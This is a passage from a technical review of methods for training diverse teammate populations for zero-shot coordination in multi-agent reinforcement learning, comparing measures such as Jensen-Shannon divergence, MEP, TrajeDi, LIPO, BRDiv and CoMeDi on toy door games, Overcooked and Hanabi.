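With more than two teams, the population's JSD can be high even if some teams are copies of each other. For example, if ten teams play a game with ten doors and each chooses a different door with certainty, the JSD is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If one team switches to another team's door, the JSD falls only to 2.16. That is still 94 per cent of the maximum, although two teams are now identical and no team chooses one of the doors.

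Reporting the lowest JSD between any two teams would reveal the duplicate. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* does this for its Overcooked populations. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) instead converts the JSD between each pair of policies into a similarity score, with 1 for identical policies, and takes the determinant of the matrix of scores. If two policies are identical, so are their rows in the matrix, and the determinant is zero.

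Both measures can score a population too low. Ten teams with nine different conventions and one duplicate would score zero, just like ten copies of the same team, but would give a learning agent much more useful practice. Duplicates are also unavoidable if there are more teams than conventions. In the two-door game, two left teams and two right teams reach the highest possible JSD, although each team has an exact copy.

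The number of incompatible conventions depends on the task. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for generating teammates, found few incompatible conventions in level-based foraging but clearer incompatibility in an Overcooked kitchen.

### From values to conventions

Having different values, behaving differently and following incompatible conventions are three separate properties. Teams with incompatible conventions must behave differently, because if they acted identically in every situation, exchanging their members would change nothing and their cross-play return would equal their self-play returns. Teams that behave differently must also have different values, unless actions are tied in value, because preferring different actions means ranking them differently.

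Neither implication works in reverse. The teams with values (1, 0) and (10, 0) make the same choices, and the two left teams that wave differently are compatible. A positive JSD therefore doesn't show that teams follow different conventions. A JSD of zero in every possible situation would rule out incompatibility, again apart from ties, but training samples only some situations.

Testing for incompatibility requires returns from mixed teams. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that achieve high returns together. It finds conventions by tabulating the returns for all pairings and grouping policies that score similarly with the same partners. The two left teams would have identical rows in this table, so they would belong to one group. Researchers have to choose the number of groups, and the method places each policy in only one.

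Under the broader definition, a policy can belong to several conventions. In the repeated door game, the copying agent does well with both the left and right teams, although these teams earn nothing when paired with each other. So two teams may follow different conventions even if both do well with the same partner.

Tasks that require different roles create another difficulty. In cooperative navigation with two landmarks, two agents that always go to landmark 1 fail together, but the best partner for either is one that goes to landmark 2. Rahman and colleagues' verbal definition correctly treats the two agents as only superficially different because they share a best response. Their formula instead tests whether one agent does nearly as well with the other as with its own best response, so it would miss this pair and wrongly include a pair that splits up to cover both landmarks.

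Mixed teams can also get low returns for reasons other than different conventions. One team may be less skilled, or its best response may fail after a small change in the partner's behaviour. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduces a software library for ad hoc teamwork, notes that teammates with separate best responses may still produce similar trajectories. To compare behaviour, it therefore also trains a neural network to identify each teammate and its best response from their observations and actions. In one Overcooked kitchen, the network's representations of different pairs hardly overlapped, which suggests that the pairs behaved differently.

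## How does it differ from diversifying actions, trajectories or rewards?

Soft-value diversity compares how highly teams value their actions. Other methods compare the actions teams take, their whole trajectories or the situations they reach. Another approach gives each partner a different reward so that they behave differently.

### Actions

Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) rewards a population for using many different actions. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) average the teams' action probabilities into the same kind of population mean m as in the JSD, and reward the entropy of this mean. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For probabilities p, it is H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is zero when one action is certain and ln k when k actions are equally likely.

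Splitting the logarithm in the JSD shows how the two quantities are related:

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log pᵢ(a) − Σₐ m(a) log m(a)

The second sum contains only m because the average of pᵢ(a) over the teams is m(a). The right-hand side is therefore the entropy of the mean minus the teams' average entropy, so

H(m) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + JSD

MEP rewards randomness within a team as much as differences between teams. In the two-door game, three very different populations earn the same bonus.

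| Two teams | Average entropy | JSD | MEP bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each always chooses its own door | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Each chooses its own door with probability 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.111 | 0.693 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The task reward favours the teams in the top row, because two members who toss separate coins match only half the time. But nothing discourages random choices that don't affect the reward. Two identical left teams that wave at random earn the full bonus for waving.

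Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the bonus partly rewarded randomness. In the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, raising the diversity weight from 0 to 0.05 increased the population entropy from 0.988 to 1.791, almost the maximum of ln 6 ≈ 1.792 for the game's six actions. The JSD of five teams cannot exceed ln 5 ≈ 1.609, so at least 0.18 of that entropy came from randomness within teams. Zhao and colleagues also describe an agent that put onions down in random places.

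They regard this randomness as useful because it keeps teams exploring and stops them from settling too early. It may also prepare a learning agent for odd moves by a human partner. Teams trained with soft-value diversity usually take their highest-valued action, so they give the agent less practice with such moves.

MEP gives every team the same bonus for an action, −α log m(a). If three left teams and one right team each choose their own door with probability 0.731, MEP gives all four a larger bonus for the right door, because the population uses it less. The JSD instead pushes each left team further left, because each still favours left more than the population mean does, even with two duplicates. MEP is therefore better at directing teams toward a neglected convention, but its effect on a settled one is still weak. If all four teams always chose their own door, MEP would raise the right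 door's reward relative to the left's by 1.1α, or 0.11 at α = 0.1, while a member of a left team who switched alone would lose 1.

Zhao and colleagues first considered rewarding the average entropy plus the average KL divergence between all pairs of teams. The number of pairs grows with the square of the population size, and the KL divergence is infinite if one team never takes an action that another team uses. The entropy of the mean policy avoids both problems. It is never larger than the original measure, and the difference is the average of KL(m‖pᵢ), where m is the mean policy and pᵢ is the policy of team i. This average is large when a team almost never does something that is common in the population.

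*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* uses the JSD of the action probabilities instead, so two identical teams score zero even when they act at random. The table compares this measure with soft-value diversity at T = 1, assuming accurate Q-values and teams that always make the same choice.

| Difference between two teams | JSD of actions | JSD of softmaxed Q-values |
| --- | --- | --- |
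| Opposite doors, values (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| Opposite corners, with value gaps of 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.00005 |
| Same door, values (1, 0) and (10, 0) | 0 | 0.103 |
| One waves and the other doesn't, with no effect | 0.693 | 0 |

The action measure doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so it handles the cases of the distant corners and the stretched values correctly, but it handles the case of the meaningless gesture poorly.

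This method, called MAZE, includes the JSD in the reward, so a policy can increase its reward by steering towards situations where the population disagrees. Soft-value diversity changes the values in sampled situations but does not directly reward a policy for reaching them.

MAZE also keeps two populations, one of agents and one of partners, because the two players may have different abilities. For example, a robotic arm can lift loads that a human worker cannot, so training it with a copy of itself would prepare it poorly for working with a human. In addition to the JSD, MAZE uses an archive of past partners to keep the partners diverse. It describes each partner by its returns with the current agents. It adds a new partner if the partner's returns are far enough from those of the most similar partner in the archive, and otherwise keeps one of the two at random. Two partners who both choose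 left but wave differently would have the same returns, so this step can remove duplicates that the JSD counts as different.

Scalable Population Training, the method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, is closer to soft-value diversity because it works on Q-values. All partners share a recurrent network that processes the history, and each has its own small module that estimates the value of each action. The intended objective is the mutual information between the action and the partner's identity, which equals the JSD if all partners are equally likely to be playing.

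To obtain a gradient, soft-value diversity uses a softmax. Scalable Population Training instead takes the action that one partner chose and lowers the Q-values that all the other partners give it. The loss contains

α Σ Q(uᵢ, h, a)

where a is the chosen action, h is the history and the sum runs over the other partners' modules uᵢ. This needs no temperature, but its push doesn't weaken once the partners disagree. It continues to lower the left door's value for a partner that already prefers right. With raw Q-values, unlike with a softmax, a module can also reduce the loss by lowering all its values equally, which leaves its choices unchanged.

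In two-player Hanabi, the term nevertheless kept the partners different when α = 1. With α = 0, they soon chose the same action in nearly every situation. Setting α = 10 made them play worse with each other without making them more diverse.

Comparing partners also takes little compute, since one pass through the shared network gives every partner's Q-values for the same history. On a server with 128 GB of memory and 48 GB of graphics memory, TrajeDi and MEP could train a population of only one in five-player Hanabi, because each agent needed its own replay buffer. Scalable Population Training could train eight partners on the same server.

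### Trajectories

In a long task, a convention may consist of a sequence of actions, none of which is unusual on its own. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore compare the probabilities of whole trajectories. Their TrajeDi objective includes

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) log [P(τ | πᵢ) / P̄(τ)]

where πᵢ is team i's policy, τ is a trajectory and P̄ is the average of the teams' trajectory probabilities. As in Yuan and colleagues' trajectory ratio, the environment's contribution cancels.

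A single trivial action can maximize this measure, so Lupu and colleagues add a discount factor γ, separate from the reward discount. For each step t, the discounted version raises the action probability at step t′ to the power γ^|t−t′|, so actions further from t count less. It then averages the comparison over all steps t. At γ = 1 the result is the JSD of whole trajectories, and at γ = 0 it compares one action at a time.

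The game with 49 chances to wave before choosing a door shows the limits of this adjustment. In the table, each team always makes the same choices.

| Pair of teams | γ = 1 | γ = 0 | Cross-play return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave differently 49 times, choose the same door | 0.693 | 0.679 | 1 |
| Wave alike 49 times, choose different doors | 0.693 | 0.014 | 0 |

At γ = 1, the decisive choice and the waving both count fully. At γ = 0, the waving counts 49 times as much as the choice of door. Intermediate values don't help here, because a probability of zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The discount has a gradual effect only if the policies keep some randomness. Accurate Q-values at T = 1 would give 0 for the compatible pair and about 0.002 for the incompatible pair, which ranks the pairs correctly but by a very small margin.

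Trajectory probabilities can also make training unstable. Estimating the gradient involves reweighting one team's trajectories by how likely they are under another team's policy. If each action in a 50-step trajectory is 2.72 times as likely under one policy as under the other, these ratios multiply to a weight of about 5 × 10²¹. Zhao and colleagues point out that the variance of the gradient could therefore be unbounded. MEP and soft-value diversity avoid this multiplication because they compare action probabilities within one situation at a time.

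Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi on a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column from a 10 × 10 table. The reward is 1 for the first column with either of the first two rows, and for eight other combinations, each with its own row and column. Some near misses give a reward of 0.02. The first column is the sensible choice for strangers because it gives the row player two ways to succeed. But a row player whose partner picks columns at random would expect a reward of 0.100 from either of the first two rows and up to 0.104 from the others, so early learning can lead the players away from the first column.

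The researchers trained 50 populations of two policies, each population with a shared best response. With TrajeDi, the best responses always found the first column and scored as well with unfamiliar partners as in self-play. Without the diversity term, they scored only slightly better than chance with unfamiliar partners, much like agents trained alone.

Diversity helped because of the shared best response. TrajeDi's objective includes each policy's self-play return and the return that the best response earns with each policy. If one policy chooses the first row and the other the second, the JSD is at its maximum and the best response can still earn 1 with both. If the policies used two of the other eight solutions, the JSD would be just as high, but the best response would fail with at least one of them. In this game, TrajeDi therefore favours policies that act differently but remain compatible.

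Soft-value diversity on its own would instead favour teams that use different columns. If the column player always chooses the first column, accurate Q-values are 1 for both of the first two rows, whichever row the team uses. Two teams that share this column but use different rows would therefore have a JSD of zero, while teams with different columns would have a positive JSD. This preference helps build a population with different conventions, but it doesn't identify the convention that strangers should choose.

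### Recognisable behaviour

Some methods train another network, a discriminator, to predict which partner is playing. Its input z can be an observation or a trajectory, and the partners receive a bonus proportional to log q(u | z), where q(u | z) is the probability it assigns to the correct partner u. With N equally likely partners and a perfect discriminator, the average of log q(u | z) is the mutual information between u and z, minus ln N. If z is a single action, the mutual information is again the JSD. The advantage of a discriminator is that researchers can choose its input.

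*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) gives one agent a random number, called its "intent", at the start of each game. The agent's partner tries to infer the intent from what the partner observes, and both receive a larger reward when the guess is good. The agent with the intent should therefore develop recognisable styles of play, and its partner should learn to cooperate with all of them.

A small guessing game shows what the bonus can encourage. Player 1 sees a cat or a dog and can leave for 1 point, send a 0 or a 1, or give up 5 points to lift a curtain and show player 2 the animal. Player 2 can leave for 0.5 points or guess the animal, earning 10 if right and losing 10 if wrong. In self-play, one pair can learn that 1 means "cat" and score 10, but another may learn the reverse. The safe solution for strangers is to lift the curtain and score 5.

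Lucas and Allen gave the bonus priority over the task reward. With four intents, player 1 used each of its four actions to signal one intent, whatever animal it saw. Player 2 learned to rely only on the lifted curtain, and all ten independently trained pairs could work together. With two, three, five or six intents, private codes remained and some pairs failed. The method succeeded with four intents because their number matched the number of actions, which made player 1's messages useless for describing the animal.

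In other tasks, such signalling could be a waste. Two left teams could earn the bonus just by waving differently, because the discriminator would recognise them perfectly. The bonus can also conflict with the task. When Lucas and Allen added Any-Play to an existing Hanabi method, its self-play score fell from 23.9 to 21.6, although its score with partners from other algorithms rose.

Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, apply a discriminator to two simulated robots that tidy a house, set a table or put away groceries. They train one network to produce eight behaviours and reward it when the discriminator can identify the behaviour from a trajectory of states. In table setting, for example, one behaviour might be to fetch the bowl and another to fetch the fruit. They prefer states to actions because different actions can have the same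 effect. This is common in their simulator, where trying to pick up an object that is out of reach does nothing.

The discriminator's input was less restricted than this argument suggests. It received the robots' positions and a list of their actions over the last 40 steps, so it could also tell behaviours apart by actions that had no effect. Like MEP, the objective also rewards randomness within each behaviour, but random play earns less if it makes behaviours harder to recognise. Removing the discriminator roughly halved the success rate with unfamiliar partners in table setting, so recognisability probably captured some useful differences.

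Soft-value diversity doesn't need a discriminator, but a discriminator can detect a pattern spread over many steps, even if the partners' Q-values are very similar at each step.

### Situations

Fu, Du and colleagues argue in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* that differences in actions are a poor measure of differences in strategy, and that the distance between the resulting states also matters. In their football example, an idle player far from the ball can take random actions without affecting the attack. An action-based measure of diversity may then be high even though the team's strategy hasn't changed.

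In their second example, an agent crosses a small grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two routes stay near the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. TrajeDi's whole-trajectory measure gives the pair of diagonal routes the same score as a mixed pair of one diagonal route and the edge route. Its single-action version rates the diagonal pair as more different, with a score of 1/2 compared with 1/8 for the mixed pair. A measure based on the distance between the visited squares gives 5.7 for the diagonal pair and 11.3 for the mixed pair, which is probably closer to how people would judge them.

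SIPO, a method from Fu and colleagues, rewards a new policy for visiting states far from those that earlier policies visited. To compare two policies, it matches the states they visit and averages a function of the distance between them. Checking only for shared squares would rate any two routes with none in common as completely different, whether they ran side by side or far apart.

The idle footballer's actions would not affect accurate Q-values, just as waving does not. On the grid, all shortest routes would also have the same value, because they are equally good for an agent on its own. If a partner had to meet the agent halfway, both the values and the conventions could differ.

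Distance is an unreliable measure of compatibility in such a task. Two teams that meet at neighbouring squares are nearly identical by distance but may still miss each other in cross-play, while teams that take distant routes to the same meeting place may be fully compatible. SIPO also needs a sensible measure of distance, which is easier to define for positions on a pitch than for camera images.

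SIPO trains policies one at a time, and each new policy must differ from the earlier ones, which stay fixed. Fu and colleagues prove that with half the required distance between policies, this approach can match the total return of joint training with the full distance, provided it finds the best policy at each stage. In a simple navigation task with four landmarks, sequential training found 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for joint training. With five landmarks, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2.

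Macop's first population in predator-prey had a similar problem, since three of its four teams caught the same prey. Fixed predecessors might have helped, but the teams could not then have trained in parallel. The gain might also be smaller than in the navigation task, where joint training had to satisfy a separate distance requirement for each pair of policies.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to trajectories. Two cooks may take different paths through a kitchen although both only carry onions. The method prompts a large language model to describe varied behaviours and write a program for each description. It measures diversity by the distance between numerical representations of the descriptions, which can distinguish an onion carrier from a cook who serves soup. But descriptions can differ more than the conventions behind them. They can also be too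 similar, since "always go left" and "always go right" may be close in wording although the teams are incompatible.

### Rewards

If one convention is slightly worse than another, a diversity term has to outweigh the difference in reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes an Overcooked kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. All the self-play partners in a Fictitious Co-Play population made onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the learning agent added onions and ruined it.

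The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play, gives one partner a private reward such as

R(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ counts events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w sets how much each event raises or lowers the partner's private reward. The other agent still maximises the task reward and learns to work with this partner. After training, the partners with private rewards form the population used to train the learning agent.

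A private reward changes the partner's true Q-values. Suppose again that the left door pays a team 1 and the right door pays 0.8, but one partner privately receives 1 for choosing right and 0 for choosing left. Its Q-values should favour right, and its teammate does best by choosing right too. The partner can keep this worse convention because nothing in its reward favours the better one. Under soft-value diversity, all teams keep the task reward, and the diversity term changes only their value estimates.

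The paper also proves that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its policy alone. A hidden reward of zero already satisfies this, because every policy is then equally good for the partner, and the other agent can play its best response to that policy. The result doesn't show that training with randomly chosen rewards will find the policies that matter.

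Random rewards often produce duplicate policies. A partner that receives u for left and v for right chooses right whenever v is greater than u, so a thousand different pairs of rewards lead to only two policies. Hidden-utility self-play therefore filters the population by how often each partner causes each event. Researchers also have to list the relevant events first. If the list includes cooking tomatoes but not passing them over a particular counter, random rewards may add little variety in how partners pass ingredients.

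Social value orientation, an idea from psychology, varies how much agents care about others' rewards. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give agent i the reward

rᵢ cos θᵢ + r̄ sin θᵢ

where rᵢ is its own reward, r̄ is the average reward of the others, and the angle θᵢ sets its attitude towards them. An angle of 0° makes it selfish, and 90° makes it care only about others.

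This produces little useful variety when all rewards are shared, because rᵢ and r̄ are then equal and the formula only multiplies the task reward by cos θᵢ + sin θᵢ. This factor is 1 at 0° and 1.41 at 45°, but the best policy is the same at both angles. The factor would also scale the Q-values, so soft-value diversity could count two teams as different when only their reward scale differs. Below −45° the factor is negative, and the agent tries to make the team fail.

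Madhushani and colleagues instead studied games in which players' interests partly conflict. In their versions of Stag Hunt and Chicken, training with varied partners led the learning agent to adjust its behaviour to its partner. In games without several equilibria, it learned one policy for all partners. In a single round of their Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting is the best response to any partner because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

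In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), partners share the final goal but receive different rewards for intermediate steps. The training reward in Overcooked is the reward for completed orders plus a weighted sum of six features, such as putting an ingredient in a pot or standing near one. The method chooses ten sets of weights and trains a TrajeDi population for each. The final agent takes the most common action among the ten best responses.

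The paper compares four ways of choosing weights: asking a language model, using a network that predicts performance, sampling evenly across each weight's range, and sampling at random. The predictive network covered 63 per cent of the possible range on average, compared with 97 per cent for even sampling, yet its agents had the highest task reward in two of three kitchens. Varied rewards, like varied Q-values, therefore don't guarantee useful partners.

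MEP, MAZE, discriminators and SIPO also add a bonus to the reward during training, which changes the values their policies learn. But their bonuses depend on how other partners behave, whereas a tomato lover's private reward stays the same even if every other partner starts to prefer tomatoes.

| Method | Signal | Main cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft-value diversity | JSD of softmaxed Q-values | Every team values the same situations | Depends on reward scale and accurate values |
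| MEP | Entropy of the mean policy | Every team's action probabilities | Rewards random play by identical teams |
| MAZE | JSD of action probabilities | Two populations and an archive | Counts meaningless gestures |
| Scalable Population Training | Other partners' Q-values for the chosen action | One network with a module per partner | Can lower values without changing choices |
| TrajeDi | JSD of trajectories | Potentially very noisy gradients | One trivial action can count as much as a decisive one |
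| Discriminators | How recognisable each partner is | An extra network to train | Rewards any distinguishing mark |
| SIPO | Distance between visited states | Sequential training and a suitable distance | Misses incompatible choices that lie close together |
| Varied rewards | Private preferences or intermediate rewards | Many training runs and a list of relevant events | Duplicate partners, or partners that neglect the task |

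## Is it better to demand that teams be incompatible?

Several methods use a training objective that rewards a team for doing well with its own members and badly with members of other teams. Under such an objective, two left teams gain nothing by waving differently, because they still earn the full reward when their members are mixed.

### Low returns with other teams

Charakorn and colleagues call their method LIPO, for "learning incompatible policies". Each team A in the population maximises

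J(A, A) − λ · max J(A, B)

where J(A, A) is its self-play return, J(A, B) is its cross-play return with team B, and the maximum runs over all the other teams. Training therefore needs two kinds of episodes. The members of A play with each other, and they also play with members of the other teams. The training program finds the team with which A scores highest, then updates A to raise its self-play return and lower that cross-play return. All the teams train at the same time.

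LIPO penalises duplicates heavily because its cross-play term is the maximum over the other teams. When one of ten teams copied another's door, the population's JSD fell by only 6 per cent. Under LIPO, the copy's cross-play term rises from 0 to 1, however many other teams there are.

LIPO can also keep a slightly worse convention. Suppose the left door gives a reward of 1, the right door gives 0.8, and the population already has a left team. A second left team would score 1 − λ and a right team would score 0.8, so the right team scores higher if λ is above 0.2. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change this threshold, but would change the softmax in soft-value diversity.

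A large λ can produce incompetent teams once the population has used up the available conventions. In the ordinary two-door game, a third team that repeats an existing team's door scores 1 − λ. If its members toss coins, they score 0.5 with each other and with both existing teams, for a total of 0.5 − 0.5λ. Tossing coins therefore scores higher when λ is above 1.

In a one-step matrix game and a task where agents meet at landmarks, LIPO found more solutions than the methods Charakorn and colleagues compared it with. But it did not always avoid repeats. In one run on a version of Overcooked with several recipes, two of its teams preferred tomato and carrot salad and two preferred chopped lettuce. Teams that preferred the same recipe could still divide the work in incompatible ways, but we can't tell from the recipes alone.

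LIPO includes a second bonus for variety within a team, since different behaviours can be fully compatible. Each agent receives a random input and gets a higher reward if a discriminator can identify that input from the agent's observations and actions. In the landmark task, a small bonus made the agents' paths more varied, but LIPO found all four landmarks with or without it.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) compares cross-play with a diversity term on action probabilities. In its game, two players each make three left-or-right moves without seeing the other's moves. One convention only requires the first player to start with left and the second to finish with left, so random players succeed a quarter of the time. The other convention allows only one sequence of six moves, which random players find one time in 64.

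ADAP, the action-based method, almost always trained two teams that followed the easy convention and differed in moves that didn't matter. When Sarkar and colleagues instead subtracted the cross-play return with the first team, the second team consistently learned the rare convention. Soft-value diversity would probably fall in between. If its Q-values were accurate, differences in irrelevant moves wouldn't count as diversity, but it would only weakly push a team away from the easy convention once the team had settled on it.

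### What a low return proves

Charakorn and colleagues show that incompatible policies cannot be similar. Yuan and colleagues extend the result to a learning agent that meets one set of teammates after another. Suppose teammates i and j are ε-similar, so any trajectory is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times as likely with i as with j. Then for any learning agent,

(1 − ε) · J(agent, j) ≤ J(agent, i) ≤ (1 + ε) · J(agent, j)

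The expected return is a sum over trajectories of probability times return. If no return is negative and no probability changes by more than a fraction ε, the sum cannot change by more than that fraction either. This can fail when some returns are negative. If returns of 1 and −1 are equally likely, the expected return is 0. Changing the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45 changes each by only 10% but raises the expected return to 0.1, which is outside the bounds because any multiple of 0 is 0.

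It follows that teammates i and j are not ε-similar if J(agent, i) is below (1 − ε) · J(agent, j). If an agent earns 10 with one set of teammates and 6 with another, the probability of at least one trajectory must differ by 40 per cent or more between the two sets. In the two-door game, an agent that always chooses left earns 1 with the left team and 0 with the right team, so these teams are not ε-similar for any ε below 1.

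The converse is false, because dissimilar teams can earn the same return with an agent. For example, the two left teams that wave differently earn the same return with an agent that always chooses left. Even the left and right teams, which never choose the same door, both earn 0.5 with an agent that chooses a door by tossing a coin.

A low cross-play return also does not prove that the difference between teams is useful. A team that acts at random does badly with strangers too, so these objectives include the self-play return.

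### A best response for each teammate

BRDiv (best-response diversity), the method of Rahman and colleagues, trains K teammates and a best response for each. It records the returns in a table, where C(i, j) is the return of teammate i with the best response to teammate j. Collecting the terms of their metric gives

BRDiv = (2K − 1) · Σ C(i, i) − 2 · Σ C(i, j)

where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j. In the two-door game, a left and a right teammate score 3 · 2 − 0 = 6, while two left teammates score 3 · 2 − 2 · 2 = 2.

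Comparing teammates by their best responses helps when partners need different roles. For example, two teammates that always go to landmark 1 fail when paired with each other, but BRDiv correctly treats them as duplicates because they have the same best response.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Each teammate plays with its own best response and with the best responses to other teammates.
2. A shared critic, a network that estimates returns, learns to predict every entry in the table.
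3. For each recorded step, the program replaces the entry for the pair that was playing with an estimate based on the rewards they received. It then calculates how much this changes BRDiv.
4. The program makes the players' recorded actions more likely if BRDiv rose and less likely if it fell.
5. It discards the recorded episodes and collects new ones.

Rahman and colleagues trained learning agents with populations of teammates from BRDiv, TrajeDi and Any-Play, then tested them with unfamiliar partners. BRDiv gave the best overall results when agents had to meet in a corner or forage together. In these two tasks, a population's BRDiv score correlated with the learning agent's return (0.77 and 0.80). But in a cooking game, BRDiv did worse than other methods when agents were tested with hand-written partners that could do only part of the job. Every BRDiv teammate learns to do well with its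 best response, so the learning agent gets little practice with weak partners.

### Different enough, or as different as possible?

Minimising cross-play can exclude a convention that works moderately well with others. Rahman, Cui and Stone, in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, give a game with three actions and these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
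| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best response to each action is the same action, so a learning agent should practise all three. But a population of A, B and C has a BRDiv score of 5 · 22 − 2 · 16 = 78, while a population of A, B and a second B has a score of 5 · 22 − 2 · 12 = 86. Changing the weight on cross-play cannot reverse this ranking, because both populations have a self-play total of 22 and the one with the duplicate has the lower cross-play total.

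The minimum coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate, and from which no policy can be removed without losing this property. In this game it consists of always choosing A, always choosing B and always choosing C. In most tasks, finding the full set is infeasible, so Rahman, Cui and Stone's method, L-BRDiv, looks for K of its members. It maximises Σ R(i, i) under the constraints

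R(j, i) + τ ≤ R(i, i) and R(i, j) + τ ≤ R(i, i) for all j ≠ i

where R(i, j) is the return of agent policy i with teammate j, and τ is a small positive margin. Action C satisfies these constraints because it earns 6 with itself and 4 with the others. A second B fails because it earns 6 with both copies.

L-BRDiv gives each constraint its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. At each update, it picks an agent policy and a teammate at random and has them play together. It trains them to raise their return if they belong together and, if not, to lower it in proportion to the relevant weights. Every so often it raises the weights of violated constraints and lowers the weights of satisfied ones, but never below zero. The pressure on mismatched pairs to fail can therefore disappear once the margin is large enough.

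L-BRDiv found all three policies in the matrix game, while BRDiv and LIPO found two. Only L-BRDiv found all four conventions in a version of the corner task with unequal rewards. In a foraging task with six possible orders for collecting three objects, it found five orders in three runs and four in another. When all four corners gave the same reward and mismatches gave none, L-BRDiv had no advantage, and BRDiv did slightly better.

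### Macop's combined objective

Macop measures incompatibility with the current learning agent, so its teams don't have to play with each other. For n teams, Yuan and colleagues maximise

(1/n) Σ J(i, i) + α_div · JSD − α_incom · (1/n) Σ J(agent, i)

The learning agent stays fixed while the teams train. It then learns to cooperate with them, and the process repeats until Macop no longer finds incompatible teams.

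The JSD separates the new teams from each other, while the incompatibility term separates them from teams the agent can already handle. In the ten-round door game, an agent trained only with left teams always chooses left, so it earns 10 with a left team and 0 with a right team. The incompatibility term therefore favours right teams, but it allows every new team to choose right, which the JSD discourages.

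Suppose the agent then learns to copy its partner's last choice. This works well with both the left and right teams, so neither is very incompatible with the agent. But a team that alternates between left and right earns 10 by itself and only 1 with the copying agent. The incompatibility term now favours alternating, even if the old left and right teams are no longer in the population.

This makes the result depend on the agent's weaknesses. If its network is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, a team can reduce the return by leading the agent into one, even if the team has no new convention to teach. The JSD doesn't correct this, because it can also reward unreliable values in situations that few teams visit.

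### Sabotage

A team can also lower its cross-play return by recognising strangers and refusing to cooperate with them. Suppose players in the ten-round game may refuse to choose a door, in which case neither earns anything that round. A new team chooses right in the first round and left in the other nine, but if the first choices differ, its members refuse to choose in the remaining rounds.

This team earns 10 by itself and 0 with a left team. LIPO gives it the same score as a team that always chooses right, although it uses the left door in nine rounds out of ten. Sarkar and colleagues call the opening move a handshake. A learning agent could earn the full reward by learning this one handshake, and would learn little about partners who really prefer the right door.

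*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* measured this behaviour with a simpler version of LIPO. The agents played a quarter of their training games with one fixed partner, with the sign of the reward reversed in those games. They averaged about 23.9 points with themselves and almost none with that partner. With that partner, they played between 1.1 and 2.4 cards per game that they could tell were unplayable, which lost the team lives. They did the same with unfamiliar partners, at about 1.6 cards per game.

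The paper's own method, ADVERSITY, reduced the number to 0.1 or less. At each training step, it generates a different set of hidden cards that fits what the player has seen, as if another partner had played the game so far. The player then cannot tell from the history which partner it has. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this doesn't work in games such as the original Overcooked, where players see everything and can sometimes tell from the history that their partner is a stranger.

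Researchers disagree about how much sabotage matters. Charakorn and colleagues warn that LIPO's agents may be unsuitable partners for humans, but expect an adaptive agent trained with them to learn to follow its partner. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against excluding sabotaging teammates, because a stranger might behave that way. But they note that such partners are hard to learn from, because the learning agent has to happen upon the right sequence of actions before it earns a good return. In their experiments, they hid information about the teammate so that agents could not recognise strangers.

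I think the difficulty of learning matters more for a small population. There are endless possible handshakes, and practice with one is unlikely to help with another. Macop's objective has no term that prevents sabotage. Teams trained on return and JSD alone never play with strangers, so their training doesn't reward sabotage.

### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, trains teams one at a time and adds episodes that make sabotage costly. The first team trains by self-play. Each new team N then maximises

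J(N, N) − α · J(N, M) + β · J_mixed(N, M)

where M is the earlier team with which N currently scores highest. The last term comes from mixed-play:

1. Choose a random time within the episode.
2. Until then, take each player's action at random from either N or M, and don't use these steps for training.
3. From that time on, let N control both players, and record their actions and rewards.
4. Train N to maximise the recorded return.

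A member of N may therefore face a situation that looks like play with a stranger, even though its partner for the rest of the episode is a teammate from N. If it refuses to cooperate, its own team loses reward.

In the ten-round game, an average of 4.5 rounds remain for N after the switch. If N is the team with the handshake and M is the left team, their first choices differ half the time, and N's members then refuse to play. This team's mixed-play return is therefore 2.25, compared with 4.5 for a team that always chooses right, so CoMeDi favors the right team for any positive β.

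A small β still may not stop sabotage if training fails to find the right team. Suppose the alternative is a team that chooses right once and then left whatever happens. It earns 9 with the left team and 4.5 in mixed-play. Compared with this team, sabotage lowers cross-play by 9 and mixed-play by 2.25, so sabotage scores higher when β is less than four times α.

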